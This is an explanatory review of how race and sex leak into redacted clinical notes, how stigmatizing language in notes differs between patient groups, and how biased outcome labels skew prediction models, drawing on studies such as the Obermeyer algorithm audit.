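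The researchers trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients to predict the treatment. Its inputs were the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition, but not race. They then compared its recommendations for the Black and white patients left out of training, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each size of gap. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10.

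By the formula in the previous section, the share of an old gap that comes back equals R². With equal numbers of Black and white patients, and bell curves as before, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to an R² of about 0.33, so about a third of the old gap should come back. The simulation gave about the same share, though the match may be partly luck, because the simulation left out newborns and used a simpler model than the one that reached 0.83. An AUC of 0.73 corresponds to an R² of about 0.16, so deleting the 50 most telling words might cut the share that comes back from a third to a sixth.

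The researchers assigned the invented treatment without looking at the notes, so the notes could help predict it only by giving clues to race. Sicker patients did not get more of it, as they might with a real treatment, so differences in health cannot explain the gap in the recommendations. The simulation therefore shows that a model can reproduce a racial gap in treatment from redacted notes.

It cannot show how large the effect is in practice, because real treatment depends partly on how ill people are, and real bias may be less uniform. If staff gave less pain relief mainly to patients they found demanding, the notes would record what caused the unequal treatment, and a model could reproduce more of the gap than it could from the patients' race alone.

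The simulation also starts with biased treatment decisions. If Black and white patients had received the treatment equally often, the clues to race would not have affected average recommendations. Whether a hospital should worry therefore depends on its past treatment decisions as well as its notes.

### How far the finding holds

Adam and colleagues' redaction left in obvious clues, including "Baptist", "kosher" and "Hebrew". But when they deleted the 25 strongest words for each race, they could still predict race with an AUC of 0.73. They ran that test only on the Boston notes, where a somewhat longer list of redacted words would therefore not have been enough. A much longer list would remove more and more medical facts. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, also found that models can learn race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone, and those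 values often appear in notes.

The restriction to Black and white patients is a more serious limit, because separating two groups is easier than separating many. In *What's in a Note?* (2018), Boag, Doss and colleagues tried to distinguish white from non-white adults using notes from the same Boston hospital. Their best AUC was 0.62. Their most complex model, a neural network that processed the notes in order, reached only 0.53.

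Boag and colleagues thought race was hard to predict because clinicians seldom write it down. Since 71% of the patients were white, staff may have treated white as the default. When a note did mention ethnicity, it was usually to record a language barrier. Adam and colleagues attribute the weak result to grouping all non-white patients together. Boag and colleagues also kept only the 20 most distinctive words of each note and at most 24 notes per patient, which discarded many small clues.

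The 2018 study got the weaker result even though it did not delete any words for race. When a hospital tests its own notes, a low AUC may therefore only mean that the test was poor.

The Boston notes are also old (2001 to 2012), and both hospitals' notes were written by intensive care nurses. Other kinds of notes have since given similar results, though mostly weaker ones. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, keywords about sleep alone, taken from 111,078 primary care notes on 44,244 children, predicted the children's race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72. They distinguished Black from white children most clearly. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that a single internal feature of a language model separated Black from white patients with an AUC of up to 0.72 in discharge summaries, only 4.3%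 of which mentioned race.

A newer study, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), covers more groups (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other). It used the account of the hospital stay in discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a more recent dataset from the same Boston hospital. The researchers tested equal numbers of patients from each of the five groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A simple word-based model trained on the clinicians' own text identified the correct group 33% of the time, with an average AUC of 0.66. That text was not redacted, so a few direct mentions of race may have helped.

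Liu and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from 2024, write the same part of the summary from the rest of the discharge note. Fewer than 1% of its summaries named a racial or ethnic group, but a word-based model could still guess the group correctly 34% of the time. Telling the LLM to stay neutral and avoid cues to race lowered that figure by less than half a percentage point, and 46% of the summaries now contained terms such as "race" or "racial identity". A summary written by software can therefore pass on clues to race or ethnicity from the original notes.

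The study also shows that an audit can easily miss the signal. The researchers tried to recover race from the numbers Llama computes as it processes a note. The numbers for the last token alone gave about 23% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The average over all tokens gave between 27% and 35%, depending on the layers and method.

### Recovering a patient's sex

Sex is much easier to recover than race. In the 2018 study, Boag and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.91, but they had left gendered words in the notes, so the result does not test redaction. The strongest predictors were words such as "man", "he", "she" and "woman", which a program could delete.

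Their list also includes words that would probably remain after redaction. "Wife" and "husband" were among the top five, and a thorough redactor could replace both with "spouse". "Prostate" and "breast" came next, and a redactor could not delete them without hiding medical facts. Words with no fixed link to either sex ranked lower, including "trauma", which pointed to men, and "nausea" and "commode", which pointed to women.

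Some researchers have gone beyond fixed lists. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021), for example, used language models trained to classify gender to find and remove gendered language in two sets of clinical notes. But no method can remove every sign of a patient's sex without also removing information the prediction model needs, because the body parts and conditions that reveal sex are often the reason for the visit.

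### When a model supplies the missing attribute

Unlike the models discussed so far, a general LLM has not been trained on labeled patients, and its guesses can be badly wrong. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) gave three small LLMs sentences from Boston notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country of origin, and asked each model whether the patient was white, Black or Asian. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of the 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of similar size, made that mistake only 27 times.

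Russian was the most common language among these white patients. Adam and colleagues found that the word "Russian" was the strongest sign that a patient in New York was white. A model trained on local records can therefore correctly infer race from the same kind of clue that misleads a general LLM.

LLMs will also assign a sex when the text gives no clear sign of one. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 50 short cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. The researchers then removed every mention of sex and told four LLMs to answer "male" or "female", ten times for each case. ChatGPT (gpt-4o-mini) answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four models are now old.

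The answers also varied by specialty. All four models labeled every psychiatry, rheumatology and hematology patient female and every urology patient male. But the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, and "every patient" may mean a single case that a model answered the same way ten times.

The models' answers might also reflect real differences between the sexes in how common diseases are. Tsintsiper and colleagues reply that depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, so a model that reflected this would sometimes answer "male". That would be true if the model picked answers in proportion to their probability, but a model that always picked the more likely sex would answer "female" every time, even if the odds were only slightly in favor. Because the models were asked for a best guess, their answers do not show how much probability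 they assigned to "female".

Most of the skew came from forcing the models to choose. When they could also abstain, ChatGPT abstained every time, Claude in 84% of cases, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%.

In a third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked LLMs for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this difference is probably chance, because an LLM can give different lists when asked the same question twice, and the lists overlapped less when the researchers increased the randomness of the output, especially for ChatGPT. The researchers combined ten runs for each version to reduce this variation, but they did not compare two sets of runs on the same version.

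None of the three experiments tested the most important case for redaction, in which an LLM has to diagnose a patient from a note that omits the patient's sex. If the diagnosis rests on an unstated assumption about sex, redaction has only replaced the recorded sex with a guess. A woman with chest pain could then get advice meant for a man, and nobody reading the redacted note would see why.

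## How notes differ between patient groups

The third premise in the case for an attribute-blind model is that a redacted note describes the patient, not the writer's attitude to them. Adam and colleagues cast some doubt on this by finding the word "demanding" more often in Black patients' notes. But they were looking for anything that would help a model guess race, and a clinician can disparage a patient in words that give no clue to race. Other researchers have searched notes for disparaging wording and compared how often it appears in different groups' notes.

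### Doubt, blame and maligning

Stigmatizing language is wording that casts doubt on, blames or demeans a patient beyond what the clinical facts require. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a study of how such wording affects LLMs, divides it into three types. Doubt implies that the patient is lying, exaggerating or unreliable. Blame presents the patient as responsible for being ill, often by suggesting that they irresponsibly ignored good advice. Maligning portrays the patient as difficult or socially undesirable, sometimes just by including personal details that have no clinical use.

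| Type | Stigmatizing | More neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "the patient claims she took her insulin" | "the patient took her insulin" |
| Blame | "Unfortunately she had neglected to refill her blood pressure medication" | She ran out of blood pressure medication last week |
| Maligning | The patient's girlfriend "is lying on the bed with shoes on" and asks for a bus token | "His girlfriend is by his side but will need to go home soon" |

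The example of doubt comes from *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024). The example of blame comes from *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021), and its neutral version is invented. The detail about the girlfriend comes from Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018), which describes an experiment with two versions of the same note.

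Park and colleagues read 600 notes by 138 physicians at one clinic and collected wording that conveyed a feeling about the patient. They did not object to a plain statement that a man had stopped taking his blood pressure pills. They counted a passage as positive when the physician gave the patient's reason, as in a note that a woman had not checked her blood sugar for a month because she had lost her monitor. Giving the reason is considerate, and it also lets the next clinician know to replace the monitor.

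The same word can be stigmatizing in one sentence and neutral in another. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), annotators labeled "unwilling" neutral when a woman would not discuss someone else's psychiatric history, but stigmatizing when a woman in pain did not want to continue having her labor induced. They also labeled it stigmatizing in a note about a man who had been "unwilling to eat or get out of bed", although that could be a symptom of depression that his doctors needed to know about.

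### Quotation marks, reporting verbs and omissions

Some notes cast doubt on a patient without using openly negative words. One physician in Park and colleagues' sample wrote that a woman took albuterol, an asthma drug, for "chronic bronchitis". The quotation marks suggest that the diagnosis is wrong and that the patient is ill-informed. Other physicians quoted patients as saying that a wound had "busted open" or that a bandage had got "a li'l wet". Those quotations add no medical information but reveal something about the patient's class or race, so they can act as proxies too. Quoting a patient can also be medically useful, since an exact description of a pain can help with the diagnosis.

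Reporting verbs are harder to judge. In linguistics, an evidential is a phrase that indicates where information came from, such as "she reports numbness". Lee and colleagues count evidentials as language of doubt because clinicians can use them to pass on a statement without vouching for it. They also point out that doctors have used words like "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years. A doctor who writes that a patient "denies chest pain" usually means only that the patient answered no when asked.

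Removing an evidential can also change a note's factual meaning. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications." But the clinician did not see her take them, and a colleague trying to work out why a treatment failed needs to know that. There is less reason to hedge about symptoms, because usually only the patient can feel them. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about language, contrasts a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". A doctor could defend either phrase in a single note, but using the first mostly for white patients and the second mostly for Black patients would be unfair.

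Notes can also differ in what clinicians leave out. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analyzed 1.8 million critical care records and found that clinicians focused less on pain in notes about Black and Asian patients than in notes about white patients. Clinicians may have asked Black and Asian patients about pain less often or recorded their answers less fully, or these patients may have had less pain. If the cause is incomplete recording, a model would learn less about these patients' pain, and redaction could not help because there is no word to delete.

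### Six comparisons of Black and white patients

Most studies of this subject report an odds ratio. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, found stigmatizing language in the notes of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of white patients. The odds are therefore 54.9 to 45.1 (about 1.22) for Black patients and 46.7 to 53.3 (about 0.88) for white patients. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.39. Black patients were only 18% more likely than white patients to have such language in their notes, not 39%, because 54.9% is 18% more than 46.7%. When the wording is rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the percentages.

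An adjusted odds ratio estimates what the odds ratio would be if the groups were alike in the other respects the researchers measured, such as age and insurance.

The six main studies all used notes from US hospitals or clinics. *Testimonial Injustice* (2021) covered one internal medicine practice. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, extended that work to five hospitals and a large network of clinics. *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) used a Chicago medical center's history and physical notes, which record why a patient came, the patient's background and the treatment plan. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) used admission notes from one hospital, and Lee and colleagues used admission notes from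 three. Hulchafo and colleagues used notes on patients who gave birth at two hospitals.

| Study | Notes | What the researchers counted | How common it was | Black compared with white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Testimonial Injustice* | 9,251 | Quotations; words such as "claims" | Varied by type | Odds ratio 1.48 for quotations, 1.25 for words |
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 | 15 descriptors, such as "noncompliant" | 8.2% of patients | Odds ratio 2.54 |
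| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 | Published lists for diabetes, drug use and pain | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 percentage points more |
| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 | 13 terms, including "reports" and "denies" | 71.0% of notes | Odds ratio 1.21 |
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million | Explicit comments on credibility | 0.82% of notes | Odds ratio 1.29 |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | 206,248 | Four categories, found by a language model | 49.3% of patients | Odds ratio 1.22 |

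All six studies found more negative wording in notes about Black patients, but the size of the gap varies widely. Sun and colleagues found the largest gap. They labeled 6,818 sentences by hand and used them to train a model to tell a "non-compliant" patient from a "non-compliant balloon", a piece of medical equipment. The most common descriptor was "refused". In absolute terms, they found 5.6 more negative notes per 100 Black patients than per 100 white patients.

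The gap of 0.67 percentage points that Himmelstein and colleagues found is about 27% of the overall rate. It was wider among patients with diabetes (2.1 points) and substance use disorder (2.2 points).

Beach and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They counted words such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant", suspicions of drug seeking or of faking an illness, and remarks that the patient was a "poor historian", meaning someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness. They trained a language model to check the context, which was meant to count "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the man seem demanding rather than dishonest.

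In the study, about 1.1% of notes on Black patients and 0.7% of notes on white patients cast doubt on the patient's credibility, a difference of just under four notes in 1,000. The racial gap was larger for doubts about the patient's competence as a "historian", meaning someone who gives a medical history (adjusted odds ratio 1.50), than for doubts about sincerity (1.16). Clinicians were also less likely to call Black patients good historians (odds ratio 0.82).

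### Sex, other groups and mixed results

The evidence on sex is weaker and less consistent. In *Testimonial Injustice*, notes about women were more likely than notes about men to contain a quotation (odds ratio 1.22), but did not differ in doubting words or evidentials. Himmelstein and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the sexes in stigmatizing language, but among patients with substance use disorder, women's notes were 1.1 percentage points less likely to contain it. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the gap between Black and white patients differed between women and men.

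Markowitz found that clinicians writing critical care notes used more impersonal and more emotional language about women than about men. Such differences in style are not always disrespectful. A note that records a woman's fear may show that somebody listened to her, or it may lead the next doctor to attribute her symptoms to anxiety, depending on the rest of the note and who reads it.

The pattern for Black patients does not extend to every minority. Beach and colleagues found fewer doubts about Asian patients than about white patients (odds ratio 0.85) and more praise for them as good historians (1.30). The overall rate of doubt was the same for Hispanic patients as for white patients, because clinicians questioned Hispanic patients' sincerity less often (0.88) but their competence more often (1.20). The researchers suggest that language barriers, especially among older patients, may explain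 the doubts about competence.

Every kind of credibility term was more common in Black patients' notes except accusations of seeking drugs or narcotics, which were less common. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid those phrases with Black patients because they know the stereotype. If so, clinicians can change how they write once they recognize a problem, though they may still hold the same opinion of the patient.

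Hulchafo and colleagues found that Black patients' birth notes were more likely to contain stigmatizing language (odds ratio 1.22), but also more likely to contain positive language, such as statements that respected the patient's choices (odds ratio 1.18). Perhaps staff wrote more about Black patients, which would give both kinds of wording more chances to appear. The researchers found similar gaps when they looked at shorter and longer stays separately, but that only partly controls for the amount of text.

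Lee and colleagues made a better check by counting doubting words relative to the length of each note, and the racial gap remained. They also counted words such as "a" and "the", whose frequency should not depend on the patient's race if clinicians write in the same general style about everyone. The frequency of those words did not differ by race.

### How much depends on the word list

Estimates of the share of notes that contain stigmatizing language range from under 1% to over 70%, mainly because researchers count different things. Lee and colleagues found "denies" in 42% of notes and "reports" in 42%, with some overlap, but "claims" in only 0.27%. Their total would be far lower without ordinary verbs like "denies" and "reports". *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found rates between 42.8% and 59.1%,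 depending on the type of note.

Himmelstein and colleagues flagged 1,197 notes, but their table of listed terms includes 25,899 uses of "failure" across all the notes. If they had flagged every note containing a listed term, the flagged notes would average more than 20 uses of this word alone, so their criteria must have been stricter. Because the published list doesn't fully explain how notes were flagged, the 2.5% figure is hard to compare with figures from other studies.

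Software that uses context does not remove the problem, because people still have to decide what to teach it. In Hulchafo and colleagues' birth study, the examples of language that portrays a "difficult patient" include "Complained of itching on palms/soles". Such itching can be a sign of a liver disorder in pregnancy, and leaving it out would be a serious mistake, so the objection can only be to the word "complained". Their software was also poor at detecting doubts about a patient's credibility, which it found in the notes of only 16 of 18,646 patients.

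A crude word list can support a fair comparison if its errors are equally common in every group. Lee and colleagues argue that the errors in their list probably are, which seems reasonable for verbs like "reports". This assumption is less safe for lists that contain medical terms, because heart failure and uncontrolled blood pressure are more common in some groups than in others. A list that includes "failure" or "uncontrolled" will therefore partly measure illness.

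The same objection applies to lists of emotional words. Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, found more "fear and disgust" words in Black patients' notes than in white patients'. That category includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress". Notes on sicker patients would contain more such words, and the study adjusted only for age.

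### Illness, setting and clinician

Clinicians describe patients with some conditions more harshly than others, whatever the patients' race. In a study of 18,326 patients, *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found that people with sickle cell disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with Black patients without the disease. Their odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder, and the researchers concluded that bias against people with sickle cell disease may have more to do with opioid use than with race or chronic pain. Since most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, a prejudice against people who take opioids would still disproportionately affect Black patients.

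Diagnosis does not fully explain the difference, however. When Sun and colleagues left out patients with delirium, substance use or other mental and behavioral diagnoses, the odds ratio rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.88.

The language in notes also varies with the setting. Sun and colleagues found much lower odds of a negative descriptor in notes from outpatient care, where doctors have often known their patients for years. In Beach and colleagues' data, 17.6% of notes on Black patients came from emergency departments, compared with 9.5% of notes on white patients. Trainees also wrote a larger share of the notes on Black patients. Adjusting for setting, type of clinician, substance use and severe mental illness lowered the odds ratio from 1.46 to 1.29. More detailed measures of illness and setting might lower it further.

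But adjustment can also hide unfairness. If discrimination at work leaves more Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and doctors write more harshly about Medicaid patients, then adjusting for insurance removes a real disadvantage from the estimate. Sun and colleagues reported unadjusted figures for this reason. They found that Medicaid patients had 2.66 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with privately insured patients, a gap as large as the racial one. An adjusted ratio is closer to the effect of race on how a clinician writes about otherwise similar patients, while the unadjusted ratio describes the notes that a model will receive.

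The gap could also arise if Black patients more often see clinicians who write harshly about everyone. The studies disagree on how much clinicians differ. Bilotta and colleagues found that tone varied mainly between physicians rather than between patients, whereas Himmelstein and colleagues found almost no clustering by author. Lee and colleagues still found a racial gap after accounting for differences between clinicians.

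Finally, patient groups may differ in how often they refuse treatment, miss appointments or become angry. Sun and colleagues note that racial differences in compliance often come from distrust of medicine or from costs patients cannot afford. "Noncompliant" might then correctly describe what a patient did but mislead readers about the reason. None of the six studies compared the notes with recordings of the visits, so they cannot show how often a harsh word was justified.

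The studies make it likely that notes on Black patients in US hospitals contain somewhat more language expressing doubt or disapproval, even after adjustment for measured differences between patients. They do not show how much of this difference comes from clinicians' attitudes. The cause does not change the words a model receives, but a hospital would need to know it before choosing a remedy.

### How the wording affects other clinicians

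Stigmatizing language is a weak proxy for race. In a sample with equal numbers of notes on Black and white patients, knowing whether a note contained one of the expressions of doubt counted by Beach and colleagues would explain less than 0.1% of the variance in race, far less than the word "husband" explained among married women in Boston. The main concern is therefore its direct effect on care, since a sentence that makes a patient seem dishonest can affect how the patient is treated even if the reader doesn't know the patient's race.

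In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in severe pain. One note used neutral language and the other stigmatizing language. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, both described him as African American.

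Participants who read the stigmatizing note had a worse opinion of the patient, averaging 20.6 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.6 among those who read the neutral note. The residents also answered two questions about pain treatment, scored from 2 to 7, where a higher score meant more intensive treatment. They averaged 5.56 after the stigmatizing note and 6.22 after the neutral one. Even participants who recognized the language as stigmatizing tended to treat the pain less aggressively.

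Some of the paired sentences in the two notes differ in substance, although Johns Hopkins Medicine calls the notes medically identical. The man "is in obvious distress" in the neutral note but only "appears to be in distress" in the other. The neutral note lists eight to ten pain crises a year that typically require opioids, while the other describes him as "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. A careful doctor could reasonably draw different conclusions from these statements. The experiment therefore shows that the changes together affected treatment, but not how much of the effect came from tone alone, or whether a single "claims" in an otherwise neutral note would matter.

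The experiment also does not measure racial bias, because the patient's race was the same in both notes. Estimating a racial gap in care from its result requires knowing how much more often Black patients get such notes. Sun and colleagues report 5.6 extra negative notes per 100 Black patients, which allows a rough estimate. Even if every extra note affected a different patient and lowered that patient's pain treatment by the full 0.66 points, the average for all Black patients would fall by only about 0.04 points on the five-point range. Nearly all of that loss would fall on a few patients in severe pain, who would be harmed more than the average suggests.

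Copying can keep the wording in a patient's notes long after the visit. Sun and colleagues cite research finding that clinicians typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. Sun's team chose to study history and physical notes partly because other clinicians draw on them heavily. Ganguli, a primary care physician and researcher, points out that a doctor may paste in a negative statement without sharing the attitude behind it.

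Suppose an emergency doctor writes "poor historian" about a man who is too short of breath to answer questions. The admitting doctor copies the phrase, and it then appears in a week of progress notes and in the discharge summary. A new doctor might think that many colleagues had independently found the man unreliable, when only one had, and for a temporary reason. A researcher counting the notes that contain the phrase would count one judgment many times. A prediction model that uses all the notes from the stay would also receive the phrase repeatedly, and whether this changes its output depends on how it was trained.

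### Notes drafted by software

Ambient documentation tools might reduce this problem, because software does not become frustrated with patients, but their underlying language models are trained on text that people wrote. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial tools with the versions that clinicians signed, using notes from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, between late 2023 and mid-2025.

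The researchers divided the notes into sections, such as the history of the illness or the plan. They started with 98,331 pairs of draft and final sections and excluded about a third because the final section was empty. They searched the remaining 66,297 pairs for 251 terms from a published list and found at least one term in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. When editing, clinicians added at least one listed term to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every listed term from 2,371.

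Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians can be a net source of stigmatizing language. The totals are weak evidence for that, because many of the terms have ordinary medical meanings. "Control", which can refer to blood sugar, pain or birth control, made up 6,935 of the 19,877 mentions in the drafts, or about 35%. "Failure" appeared 1,507 times, probably often in "heart failure". The matches also included "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a common liver disease.

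The changes in particular words are more informative.

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final versions |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | fewer than 39 | 1,148 |
| refused | fewer than 39 | 167 |
| demanding | 139 | 116 |
| unpleasant | 66 | 52 |

Clinicians added many of the terms that other researchers treat as signs of doubt. "Apparently" was too rare in the drafts to be among the 30 most common terms, but it appeared more than 1,000 times after editing. "States" became more than four times as common. Clinicians also added "poor historian" 11 times and "unreliable" 13 times. "Control", the most ambiguous word on the list, became less common, so the overall increase did not come from it. These changes support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion better than the headline percentages do, though "states" is often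 a neutral reporting verb.

The drafts also contained doubting language. "Believes" appeared about five times per 100 sections. Lee and colleagues classify that word as a sign of doubt, and they found it in fewer than 1% of hospital admission notes. The settings are too different for a strict comparison, but the software seems to have its own patterns of wording. A doctor who accepts a draft unchanged accepts those patterns too, including any that make patients sound unsure of their own symptoms.

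Zhou and colleagues did not compare patient groups, so their study cannot show whether ambient tools widen or narrow the racial gap in wording. They also did not examine the recordings. If a patient said "I believe it started on Monday", then "believes" in the draft accurately reports the patient's words. Comparing recordings, drafts and signed notes would show where a doubt first appeared, which studies of ordinary notes could not show.

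Speech recognition software can also misunderstand some groups of patients more than others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Errors were more common when speakers used more features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. The interviews were not medical visits, and speech recognition has improved since then, so the figures do not apply directly to current tools.

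Some transcription errors reach the note. Zhou and colleagues cite a test with simulated visits that found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, of which 19.5%, or between two and three per note, carried over into the draft. If the software made nearly twice as many errors transcribing Black patients, as in the 2020 test, and the same share carried over, their notes would contain nearly twice as many mistakes from their own speech. The overall difference would be smaller because the software also transcribes the clinician. Transcription errors might also make a patient's history seem inconsistent, and the doctor could then describe the patient as a poor historian without realizing that the software caused the problem.

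LLMs can also introduce differences when they summarize accurate text. For a counterfactual test in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people in London, changing nothing else, and had language models summarize both. Google's Gemma emphasized physical and mental health problems more in the summaries about men and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences.

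The male and female versions of the original records described the same needs, but Gemma's summaries put women at a disadvantage even without rude or doubting words. A search for stigmatizing terms would have missed the problem, and so would a clinician who saw only the summary. Both models are now old, and these were social care records rather than hospital notes.

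## When the outcome to be predicted is recorded unequally

The fourth premise in the case for an attribute-blind model is that the recorded outcome means the same thing in every group. Training pushes a model to match its labels, even when they are wrong. If a hospital's records miss a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men, a model trained on them will underestimate women's risk.

Label bias occurs when a recorded outcome is less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, records that miss one in ten strokes among white patients and three in ten among Black patients have label bias, while records that miss one in ten in every group are inaccurate but not biased in this sense.

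Label bias and proxies often occur together, but they are different faults. Developers can at least try to delete a proxy because it is in the model's input, but redaction does not correct label bias, which is in the target. A better model does not help either, because it matches the recorded outcomes more closely, including the false ones.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which audited a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

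The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, not clinical notes. The claims gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Its maker deliberately left out race. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th. The researchers had the scores and the hospital's records, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score by how much their care cost in the following year and how ill they were.

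| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for both groups on cost but not on health. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

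The two results fit together because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including barriers such as transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors, but their data could not separate these causes.

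An audit of average scores would not have revealed the bias. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. Black patients also cost more overall ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540) because they were much sicker on average, even though less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared patients' scores with a measure of health.

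The count of chronic conditions came from diagnosis codes, so it leaves out any illness that doctors did not diagnose. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one. The blood tests are a useful second check, although they too exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

### How many more patients would have qualified

The audit's most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

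That figure is probably higher than a better algorithm would produce. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any algorithm in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, whereas selecting purely by illness would have brought in sicker white patients too.

A second experiment gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The researchers then looked at the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

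| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of flagged patients who were Black, though none of the three models was given race. The change made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it made the model less accurate depends on the program's purpose. The researchers point out that such programs work mostly by preventing medical crises, which makes avoidable cost or illness a more natural target, although a hospital that mainly wants to save money has some reason to predict cost.

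Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

### What happened after the audit

The researchers took their results to the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, again without giving the model race. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper came out, they were planning to build a better measure of health into a later version.

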